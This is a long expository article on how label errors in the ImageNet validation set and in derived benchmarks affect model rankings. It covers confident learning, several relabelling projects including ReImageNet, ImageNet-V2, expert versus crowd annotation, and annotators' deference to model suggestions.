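But the team also found a case where a higher score came with a worse result. When they trained ResNet-152 for 270 passes through the training set instead of 90, its top-1 accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3%, while its ReaL accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.8%. The differences are small, and each figure is the median of three runs. After 900 passes both scores were lower, and ReaL accuracy fell more.

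### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Beyer's team sent about half of the validation images to annotators. Northcutt and colleagues needed to check ten datasets, one with 50 million drawings, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong.

The method starts with a model that has not trained on the items under test. For each item, the model gives a probability to every class. Confident learning compares these probabilities with the recorded labels and estimates a table of how often items of each true class carry each label. One entry might be the share of all pictures that show a tiger but have the label "cheetah". The entries for correct labels lie on the diagonal, so the estimated share of errors is

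*ρ* = 1 − (sum of the diagonal entries).

In a dataset of *n* items, the method expects *ρ* × *n* errors. To choose which items to flag, it calculates a margin for each:

margin = (probability of the recorded label) − (highest probability of any other label).

If a model gives a picture labelled "cheetah" a probability of 0.05 for "cheetah" and 0.90 for "tiger", the margin is −0.85. The method flags the *ρ* × *n* items with the lowest margins.

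For ImageNet, the team used ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 images. For each image, five workers chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. This happened for 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the validation set. Error rates across the ten datasets averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for the QuickDraw sketches.

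These "errors" include more than wrong labels. For 597 of the ImageNet images, most workers saw both the labelled object and the suggested one, and for another 598 there was no majority. Workers clearly rejected the original label on the other 1,721, or 3.4% of the validation set. But the method also missed many problems. Experts examined 1,000 images it had not flagged, spending over a minute on each, and found a fault in 16%. In more than half of the faulty cases, both labels fitted the picture. The team concluded that nearly 20% of the validation labels were wrong or incomplete.

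### When the smaller model comes out ahead

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models. Removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on the suggested label over the original, the ranking nearly reversed. Larger models matched the wrong original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

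| Model | Rank on these images, original labels | Rank on these images, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 1st | 29th |
| Xception | 2nd | 24th |
| ResNet-18 | 34th | 1st |

These images made up only 2.9% of the test set after the team had removed those without a clear answer. To see what would happen if they were more common, the team removed correctly labelled images at random. If *N* is the share of originally mislabelled images, a model's corrected accuracy is

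*N* × (accuracy on the corrected images) + (1 − *N*) × (accuracy on the rest).

Suppose a large model is right on 80% of the ordinary images and 40% of the corrected ones, while a small model is right on 78% and 70%. If *N*, the percentage of images that are corrected ones, is 2.9%, the large model leads 78.8% to 77.8%, but at 9% the small model leads 77.3% to 76.4%. The models tie when *N* is 6.25%.

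For the real models, the team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 when *N* reached about 9%, six percentage points above the actual level. They advised people with noisy data to correct their test labels before choosing a model, and to consider smaller models.

That advice depends on images chosen because workers rejected the original label, which again puts models that often match ImageNet's labels at a disadvantage. The corrected labels also came from ResNet-50, so similar networks may have an advantage. ResNet-50 rose to second place on these images, behind the smaller ResNet-18. The team found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19, but a VGG network had flagged those images.

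In a later comparison on the images whose labels Northcutt's team had replaced, GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than EVA-02 against Northcutt's labels but lower against the 2026 labels. This is further reason to trust the ranking at the real error rate more than the reversal. Northcutt and colleagues also left open why larger models matched the wrong labels. The models may have learned mistakes in the training set, or their designers may have chosen settings that happened to score well on the mislabelled validation images.

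### Which models changed places in 2026

The newest labels changed more of the ranking, because the models compared were more varied. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on 48,114 images. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stayed first and second, the three multimodal language models stayed in the last three places, and the other five models all changed rank.

| Model | Type | Original labels | 2026 labels |
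|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.1% (3rd) | 88.2% (5th) |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | matches pictures to text | 86.7% (4th) | 89.0% (3rd) |
| DINOv3 | supervised | 86.5% (5th) | 87.7% (7th) |
| SigLIP 2 (smaller) | matches pictures to text | 85.8% (6th) | 88.4% (4th) |
| SigLIP | matches pictures to text | 84.9% (7th) | 87.9% (6th) |

Four of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order. In each case, a model that matches pictures to text overtook one that Volkov and colleagues class as supervised, and the original gap was less than 1.7 points. Kisel and colleagues had found the same pattern in their smaller relabelling of 625 classes, where the top two and bottom six of 13 models kept their places and the middle five changed order.

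Some of the new gaps are too small to show which model is better. The smaller SigLIP 2 model leads EfficientNetV2 by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance even with 48,114 images. It is safer to conclude that EfficientNetV2's original 1.2-point lead has disappeared than that SigLIP 2 is now ahead.

The way researchers ask multimodal language models for an answer can affect which model ranks higher more than the labels do. Kisel and colleagues gave models the full list of 1,000 class names in one test, and in another let them answer freely and matched each answer to the nearest class name. InternVL3.5 beat LLaVA-OneVision by 64.1% to 43.4% on the original labels when given the list, but lost by 59.2% to 62.0% when answering freely. In both tests, the new labels raised both models' scores but did not change which was ahead.

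### A new test set with nearly the same ranking

Relabelling keeps the same images, so it can't show whether models have become too closely fitted to them. Researchers have used the ImageNet validation set for years to choose designs and settings, and some of those choices may have scored well on its 50,000 images by chance. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new set of 10,000 images, ImageNet-V2. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and gave workers instructions based on those used for the original dataset. They tested more than 60 models on the new set.

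| Model | Original images (rank) | ImageNet-V2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1st) | 72.2% (3rd) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4th) | 72.2% (1st) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21st) | 67.0% (21st) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43rd) | 61.9% (44th) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64th) | 44.0% (64th) |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

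Each point gained on the old images came with 1.11 points on the new ones. If the later models' advantage had come from luck with the old images, it should have shrunk on the new ones. Some of the accuracy lost on the new images may still come from overfitting that affects every model equally.

A simple model of difficulty can produce both the lower scores and the steeper slope. Recht and colleagues suppose that each classifier has a skill *s*, and that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Accuracy is then

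Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take two classifiers with skills of 1.25 and 1.0, and let *σ* be 0.75. If *μ* is 0, they score 84.1% and 78.8%. If *μ* rises to 0.5, they score 72.6% and 65.5%. Both fall by more than 11 points, the order stays the same, and the gap grows from 5.3 points to 7.0. The team offered this only as an illustration. Because it gives each model a single skill, it also rules out the possibility that one model recognises objects better while another predicts ImageNet's labels better.

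ImageNet-V2 can't test that possibility well either, because its builders deliberately copied the procedure that produced the original labels. A model that has learned the labelling habits can use them on the new images too. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) relabelled ImageNet-V2 and found two or more valid labels for 47.9% of its images. Across 57 models, each extra point of top-1 accuracy went with only 0.58 extra points of ReaL accuracy, close to what Beyer and colleagues had found for strong models on the original images. The models' stable order is good evidence that they had not merely adapted to one set of pictures, but it only weakly supports the claim that they had learned what people wanted.

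### Why accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. They made three test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked the labels in all of them. The sets differed only in how many workers had to select an image for the team to include it. In ImageNet-V2 itself, where workers had selected the average image 73% of the time, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. In a set where workers had selected the average image 93% of the time, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the originals. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the range among all the convolutional networks the team tested, apart from AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy.

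Recht and colleagues tried to make ImageNet-V2 as difficult as the original ImageNet by matching the two datasets' selection frequencies, the share of annotators who judged that an image fit its label. Engstrom and colleagues showed that this matching was biased because the frequencies were noisy estimates from a limited number of annotators.

Suppose every image is either clear or doubtful, and workers select a clear image 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, 900 are clear, because a vote has already filtered them. Of 1,000 new candidates from Flickr, only 200 are clear. Ten workers judge every image, and the researchers match images that receive exactly eight votes. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of receiving exactly eight votes, and a doubtful one has a 4.4% chance.

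| Source | Clear images with eight votes | Doubtful images with eight votes | Average true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 174 | 4 | 89% |
| New candidates | 39 | 35 | 71% |

All these images have the same number of votes, but almost half of the new ones are doubtful. A model that is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones scores 79% on the ImageNet group and 66% on the new group. Its accuracy falls by about 13 points even though its ability has not changed.

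More votes reduce the bias but never remove it completely. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues calculated that the matched set behaves like a mixture of properly matched images and unfiltered candidates. With *n* voters, the share of unfiltered candidates is

(*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*),

where *α* and *β* describe the spread of selection frequencies in the candidate pool. If both are 2, the share is 29% with ten voters and 9% with 40.

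When the team collected 40 votes per image, workers selected the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the original images, so the new images were less clear. Correcting for this difference reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, give or take 1.5. The slope also fell, from 1.13 in their calculation to 1.01, so a one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of about one point on the new ones, rather than slightly more. The team suspected that other biases in data collection might explain part of the remaining gap.

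### How well ImageNet predicts practical tasks

A model can keep its lead on new web photographs and lose it on pictures from a clinic or a laboratory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what researchers can infer from benchmark results, describes a 2019 evaluation of 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification benchmarks, including CIFAR-10. The models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet, but the pictures in those benchmarks also came from the web.

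In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 models on each of six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, carefully tuning the settings. The models' top-1 ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. When the comparison included the oldest models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the six datasets. The table shows how much results changed with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among models above 70%, with all results on a scale from 0 to 100.

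| Dataset | Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | classify proteins in cell images | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify wild animals | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | detect melanoma | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | identify plant diseases | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | classify satellite images | 0.00 |

A flat line could simply mean that every model has reached the limit on an easy task. For eye disease, the team ruled this out by comparing their results with a public competition. More training data, larger images and stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures) brought ResNet-50 to 0.896 on the competition's measure of agreement with clinicians. The larger ResNet-152 reached 0.890 with similar changes, and the winning entry reached 0.936. Scores could therefore still improve, but using a better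 ImageNet model did not improve them.

Results for more recent models are similar. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope and recognising what animals are doing in drone videos. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. For example, DINOv2 and AIMv2 both reached 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks. ImageNet accuracy was still somewhat useful, since among the top models from each family, the best version of SigLIP 2 ranked first on both ImageNet and the ecology tasks.

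Stevens reports that the relationship weakens among models above 75% on ImageNet. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, falls from 0.55 for all models to 0.42 for this group. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.65, and correlations tend to fall when a comparison covers a narrower range of scores. Stevens also estimates that ranking by ImageNet score puts about 30% of model pairs in this group in the wrong order. This estimate is rough because its formula, (1 − correlation)/2, is exact for Kendall's tau, a different measure of rank agreement.

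Neither study isolates the effect of ImageNet's labels. Fang and colleagues retrained the models on each task, and Stevens trained a simple classifier on top of each model's existing features, so in both studies the final answers came from training on the new task's labels. Stevens attributes the poor match to unfamiliar kinds of images, finer distinctions between classes and many rare species, all of which would remain even if every ImageNet label were corrected.

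## Whose judgement counts when a model and a label disagree?

Relabelling a benchmark replaces one set of human judgements with another, so the result depends on whom researchers ask. For ImageNet, they have asked crowd workers, biologists, and people who trained themselves to recognise all 1,000 classes. The dataset designers' judgement also counts, because they defined what each class should contain.

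Crowd workers can settle whether a photograph shows a necktie or a keyboard, but not which species of snake it shows, and hiring more of them doesn't help much. Volkov and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels for fine distinctions. In 2020, crowd workers also accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the original labels, so their votes were little help in choosing between the two.

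Designers can say what a class name means but not what a picture shows, and ImageNet's pictures often didn't match the intended meaning of their labels. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, give the example of "kit fox". The designers meant one species, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox, and 92% of the validation images in the class show young foxes of other species. A model that answers "kit fox" for a red fox cub in this class matches the label but contradicts the designers' definition. Similarly, "leaf beetle" is the name of a family of beetles, but many of the pictures in that class show some other beetle sitting on a leaf.

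### Wild animals and dog breeds

ImageNet's builders consulted no wildlife experts, although wild animals make up 27% of the classes. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 specialists to check all 13,450 validation images in these 269 classes. Two or three specialists judged most of the images independently, and a tie counted in favour of the label. The specialists rejected 12.3% of the labels. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90% of the labels were wrong. "Goldfinch" was one of the worst classes because the label refers to a species found in Europe, Africa and Asia, but many of the pictures show the American goldfinch.

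The specialists cost about $10,000 in total, at roughly $50 an hour. Tsipras and colleagues paid more in wages for crowd work that covered fewer images, but the specialists judged only one label per image.

Specialists also disagree with one another. Luccioni and Rolnick measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The specialists averaged 0.72, so they disagreed a little over a quarter as often as they would have by chance.

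Some animals can't be identified from their photographs. Bird specialists could name the species in 86.8% of the bird pictures. The rest didn't show the necessary features, or showed birds that nobody can identify from a photograph alone. The expert who relabelled four classes for Kisel and colleagues in 2024 confirmed 68% of the "mink" labels, 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels. The expert found another 30% of the "mink" pictures too unclear to judge. European polecats are especially hard to tell from domestic ferrets, which descend from them and can interbreed with them.

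Even a confident expert may be wrong. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* notes that studies of amateurs usually treat the expert's identification as correct, although few researchers have measured how often experts err.

A dog's owner often knows its breed without looking at the picture and, as Shankar and colleagues argued, often wrote the description that the label came from. A hiker who photographs a snake has no such advantage. Even a specialist may know less than the owner, because a photograph can't always show whether a dog is a mixed breed. So the original label probably deserves more trust for dogs than for reptiles. However, this argument relies on where the dog labels came from, rather than on a count of errors like the one used against the wildlife labels.

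### Five people take the ImageNet test

Shankar and colleagues tested how well people could label images if they learned the classes properly. Three members of the team spent three months judging 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 images. About half the images came from the original validation set and half from ImageNet-V2. These judgements became the answer key. The team then waited six months, so that the three would forget the images, and added two members who had never seen them.

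All five labellers trained on other validation images, with extra practice on groups people find difficult, such as terriers and monkeys. The team wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about the hardest breeds. Each labeller then labelled 2,000 images, half from each dataset, choosing from all 1,000 classes. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image.

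The table shows multi-label accuracy on the 1,000 original ImageNet images. The team reported the figures for all classes and for objects. The approximate figure for organisms can be calculated from those two because the sample was balanced across classes.

| Participant | All classes | Objects (590 classes) | Organisms (410 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 82.5% | about 87% |
| FixResNeXt (best model) | 95.5% | 95.0% | about 96% |
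| Person A | 91.9% | 97.0% | about 85% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 98.3% | about 90% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 99.1% | about 92% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 98.8% | about 91% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 98.8% | about 95% |

All five people classified objects more accurately than the best model. On organisms, the best model was clearly more accurate than four of them and about as accurate as the fifth. All five people misclassified ten of the images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while 19 of the 27 images that all 72 models misclassified showed objects. On ImageNet-V2, each person scored within a point of their original result, while the models lost at least five points.

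The five people partly marked their own work. After the test, they reviewed their answers, mixed with models' answers to make their own harder to recognise, and changed the answer key for about a third of the 2,000 images. If they shared a misconception about a species, the key could contain it too. Their scores on organisms therefore measure agreement with the team's view after review, which a zoologist might not share.

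### A model's 676 apparent mistakes

By 2022 the best models disagreed with this key so rarely that a small group could examine every case. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) studied ViT-3B, an image classifier with three billion parameters that had made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 validation images in the key. Five members of the team reviewed these cases, using the 2020 guide, web searches and other pictures from each class. When they disagreed about an answer that nobody had judged before, they discussed it and then voted.

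In one case the model answered "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there were the same type of car with the same style of number plate, and accepted the answer.

The study's title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model classified as "bagel". ImageNet has no definition of when dough becomes a bagel, so even a professional baker couldn't settle the dispute. The team doubted that a model should lose a point for such an answer. Another picture labelled "dough" showed pieces shaped a little like parts of a jigsaw, and the model classified it as "jigsaw puzzle". The panel called this a major mistake, one that would be obvious to a person who understands the classes.

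In 298 of the 676 cases, the panel decided that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was faulty. This raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes by type and rated 40.7% of them as major.

| Type of mistake | Share of the 378 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar classes | 64.0% | a kuvasz called a Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog |
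| Naming a class similar to an object that ImageNet lacks | 14.3% | a chinchilla called a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
| Missing an unusual example of a class | 7.9% | a stove called a hamper |

Spurious correlation accounts for only about 52 images, but this doesn't show that models rarely use spurious features, because the panel reviewed only mistakes and a model that relies on a spurious cue can still match the recorded label. The category is also loose, because it includes answers that were simply very different from the label. In one clearer case, a model wrongly answered "dishwasher", and eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

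Peychev and colleagues criticised panel reviews as slow and inconsistent, and wrote a program to sort the mistakes of 962 models into categories similar to those the panels used. Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of a model's mistakes on organisms and up to 50% on artefacts, where spurious correlations were more common. The program still relies on human judgement, because the team decided by hand which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse.

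Vasudevan and colleagues also used their corrected answer key to rescore the best person from the 2020 test, who got 95.4% on organisms and 99.0% on objects. Of the two models, ViT-3B scored 97.4% on organisms and 98.1% on objects, and Greedy Soups scored 98.4% and 98.8%. People's lead on objects had almost disappeared in two years, although the 2022 panel had re-examined the models' disputed answers but not the person's.

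The panel's decisions have other weaknesses. The reviewers knew which answer was the model's and how confident the model had been. They did not review images where the model matched the key, so they couldn't find mistakes the model and the key shared. They acknowledged that they were not "world experts on dog or animal species". They relied more on a class's validation images than on its definition to decide what the class covers. This makes decisions consistent with the dataset, but it could lead a panel to accept any fox cub as a "kit fox".

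### What annotators did with GPT-4o's answers

Kisel and colleagues (2026) had annotators re-examine 2,972 images without knowing which of the answers shown came from a model. In a first pass, annotators had rejected each image's original label and recorded at least one other. On about 1,500 of these images, GPT-4o had given a valid class name that disagreed with the first-pass labels.

The table shows what the annotators decided for those images. The first two rows follow from the totals in the study.

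| Decision | Images with one first-pass label | Images with several |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the first-pass labels with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined GPT-4o's answer with the first-pass labels | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept first-pass labels without adding GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in 52.6% of the single-label cases and 49.5% of the multi-label cases. They mostly added an object that the first pass had missed when an image had several labels, but more often decided that the first pass had been wrong when the image had only one.

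Volkov and colleagues, from the same research group, are too generous about the single-label images when they describe the other half of the cases as ones where the annotators "disagreed with the model and were right". For those images, annotators kept the first label and rejected GPT-4o's answer in only 30.9% of cases, and rejected both in another 16.5%. The group concluded that people and models label better together than either does alone, and changed its own procedure accordingly.

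### Correction or deference?

Annotators may have accepted GPT-4o's answers because they were right, or because the names they were shown looked plausible. The best evidence that models can correct people comes from the expert's 2024 labels for the weasel family. On the 159 pictures used to score models, the original labels match the expert's on only 70.4%, while GPT-4o's answers match on 84.3%. Annotators' deference to GPT-4o can't explain this result, because the expert's labels came from a separate review.

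The comparison depends on one decision about what the designers intended. Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" show pets, so Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "domestic ferret". Under the original definition, a model that chose this class for a pet ferret would be wrong.

GPT-4o recognised all 26 weasels and all 65 domestic ferrets, but only 5 of the 28 polecats. An annotator who always followed its suggestions would correct many labels but regularly mislabel polecats.

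Suggestions can also help people who have already chosen their own labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for short texts, annotators saw a language model's answers only after giving their own. Their original labels were usually correct, but for most categories they had found well under 80% of the examples, and the model identified some they had missed. The labels added to ImageNet pictures with several objects may be similar corrections, since an annotator can look again and see whether the object is there.

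Experiments on other tasks show that deference is also a risk. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to score the model, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose by up to 0.56 for some labels.

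People also defer to a model when a task has a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked data that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions. Those who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, presumably because accepting a value took less work. They also changed fewer values that were already right, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Participants' attitudes to AI also affected their answers.

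Hiding the source of each answer, as the ImageNet study did, should keep annotators' attitudes to AI from affecting their choices much. But a plausible name is still tempting, and choosing one on the screen is still easier than thinking of another. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous predictions "may still nudge annotators".

Both explanations are probably true of some images, but we can't tell from the 50% figure how many each explains. A useful control would be a plausible but wrong name in each list. If annotators seldom chose it, deference would be a minor problem. Without that control, the second-pass labels are a poor basis for comparing GPT-4o with models whose answers the annotators never saw. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55% when the second-pass labels replaced the first, and some of that rise may come from annotators deferring to its answers.

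### Images with no single right answer

All these reviews assume that a careful enough judge could find the correct label or labels. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) rejects a single ground truth, arguing that it is often impossible to assign one true label when the picture or the classes are ambiguous. A majority vote then hides the ambiguity, so on this view a benchmark should keep the spread of human answers, as CIFAR-10H does.

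The argument is convincing for the unbaked bagel, and it also fits what one of Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists told them about the class "cricket". The specialist didn't personally count katydids as crickets, but noted that people in Britain call them bush-crickets. Calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect", because it depends on where one draws the boundary. The designers could settle the question by choosing a definition, but more knowledge of insects wouldn't help.

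The argument is much weaker for the sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a horned viper. The snake belongs to one species whatever viewers think, and tracing the photograph to its source helped to settle which. Treating a popular misconception about snakes as correct would reward a model for reproducing it. Shankar and colleagues describe a different case, a photograph of a shore that could belong to a lake or to the sea. The photographer presumably knew which it was, but the picture doesn't contain enough information to decide, so it is reasonable to accept both answers from a model that has only the picture.

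Votes alone can't separate legitimate disagreement from error, and both can occur in the same set of answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes how researchers reason in a circle. They take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that assumption to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate and how much is error. Breaking the circle requires other information, such as an annotator's reasons or where a photograph was taken.

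Careful reviewers often disagree. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling projects in 2024 and found that at least two projects had checked 57.2% of the validation images. Their labels matched for only 33% of the whole set, so the projects disagreed on more than two-fifths of the images they had in common. The projects used different methods and interpreted the classes differently, so many of these images may still have a right answer.

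Annotators can also say directly that a picture doesn't contain the answer. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), at least 11 people classified each outlined object and could choose "can't solve" if it was ambiguous or unrecognisable. The labels record how many people chose each class, so a doubtful object doesn't look as certain as a clear one.

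## Can new labels remove the misalignment?

New labels can correct many of ImageNet's clear errors. But relabelling teams also have to make judgement calls, such as how small an object can be and still count. Teams have made these calls differently, and the same model can score 85% or 96% depending on whose labels researchers use.

### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

The most thorough attempt so far is ReImageNet, an August 2026 reannotation of all 50,000 validation images by Volkov and colleagues. The seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but they were not experts in most of the subjects. They practised on classes chosen because they were easy to confuse, and anyone who fell short received feedback and practised again. Later, the team secretly gave several annotators the same images to check that their labels agreed.

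Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team used the WordNet tree to sort them into 97 groups, with a median of seven classes each. An annotator considering one kind of terrier therefore saw the other terrier classes too, unlike the original workers, who judged one class at a time.

Before labelling, annotators looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition based on them. ImageNet's builders had started from the dictionary definition. WordNet defines the class "ear" as a spike of grain, for example, but most pictures in the class show maize. When a name and its pictures clashed, the team preferred to rename the class and keep the pictures.

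Annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. They recorded both a keyboard and its space bar. They used either name for laptops and notebooks, because the scoring treats the two as equal. One object could also have two unrelated labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool" for a woollen cardigan. To help the annotators, an object detector proposed up to five boxes per image, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 class names with example pictures.

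The team had expected to settle the rules in advance, but the annotators kept finding cases that the rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team therefore added a mark for toys, drawings and other imitations, and similar marks for reflections and for objects that people can identify only by reading text. Annotators have since begun a second pass through the images, using the final rules and suggestions from multimodal language models. The team expects this pass to make only minor changes.

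### Where the 12% comes from

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. The figure combines three groups of images:

| What the annotators found | Images | Original label accepted | Original label rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| one valid label | 31,448 | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| several valid labels | 16,666 | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| no ImageNet class | 1,886 | 0 | 1,886 |
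| **Total** | **50,000** | **43,964** | **6,036** |

Nearly a third of the 6,036 errors are images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Annotators rejected the original labels of 4,150 of the other 48,114 images, or 8.6%.

The overall error rate also depends on whether annotators rename classes. The validation pictures for the class "canoe" all show kayaks, so all 50 labels are wrong unless annotators rename the class "kayak". That one choice changes the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. The team adjusted its definitions to suit the pictures, so a stricter reading of the original names would probably give an error rate above 12%.

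### How many images have several labels?

ReImageNet gives several labels to a larger share of images than any earlier reannotation of the validation set. The table compares five projects and shows two models' scores under four of the label sets. Each score excludes images for which the corresponding project found no valid label.

| Project | Images | Several labels | Original label rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
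|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 suspect images | 11.0% | – | – | – |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 10% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 15% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 9% | 91.4% | 77.6% |

Some shares are low because people did not check every image. Northcutt's 11.0% is 597 of the 5,440 images that a program had flagged, so it is not an estimate for the whole validation set. Beyer's annotators saw only about half the images, and roughly 29% of the ones they relabelled had several labels.

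The share also depends on how hard annotators look. At first, ReImageNet's annotators labelled every object they could find, including some a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only by zooming in and considering the rest of the scene. This made the labels depend on each annotator's persistence, so the team limited the rule to objects that people notice when they first see the picture. The team attributes its high share to the original, exhaustive approach. Another rule raises the share without extra searching. A picture of a single agaric, a type of mushroom, gets two labels because "mushroom" is also a class.

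This makes it risky to compare shares from different projects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) links the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to images with several valid labels. Anzaku and colleagues found several labels for 47.9% of ImageNet-V2's images, but their annotators chose from 20 suggestions per image, more than in most of the other projects, so this figure may overstate how much ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet. Anzaku and colleagues also cite an earlier study that examined samples from both datasets and estimated the share at 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-V2. If top-1 accuracy is ten points lower on such images, as Tsipras and colleagues found, this 4.4-point difference explains less than half a point of the 11-to-14-point fall.

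Counting small objects raises models' scores only slightly. On ReImageNet's multi-label images, EVA-02 names one of the three largest labelled objects 89.2% of the time and any labelled object 91.1%. If only the three largest counted, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.5.

Scores depend much more on how readily annotators reject the original label than on which images are used. EVA-02 scores highest with the labels from Shankar's annotators, who rarely rejected the original, and lowest with those from Tsipras's, who rejected it most often. The choice of images can't explain this difference, because with the 2026 labels EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on all three earlier projects' images. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 with all four sets of labels, but its lead is 11 points with Tsipras's labels and 18 with Shankar's.

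### Errors in datasets built from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet. Some, such as ImageNet-C, use altered versions of its pictures and so inherit its label errors. Others apply its classes to new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six of these datasets without relabelling them.

They used GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 model, which tend to make different mistakes, and considered only images on which the two models agree. On ImageNet, the agreed answer sometimes contradicts the 2026 labels, which gives an estimate of how often both models are wrong together. On the other datasets, it contradicts the recorded labels more often, and the team attributes the excess to label errors:

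estimated errors = (disagreement on the new dataset − disagreement on ImageNet) × number of images on which the models agree.

For ImageNet-V2, this is (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436 images.

| Dataset | Disagreement on ImageNet, same classes | Disagreement on the dataset | Estimated errors | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that classifiers often get wrong) | 2.6% | 14.8% | 433 | 5.8% |
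| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other imitations) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
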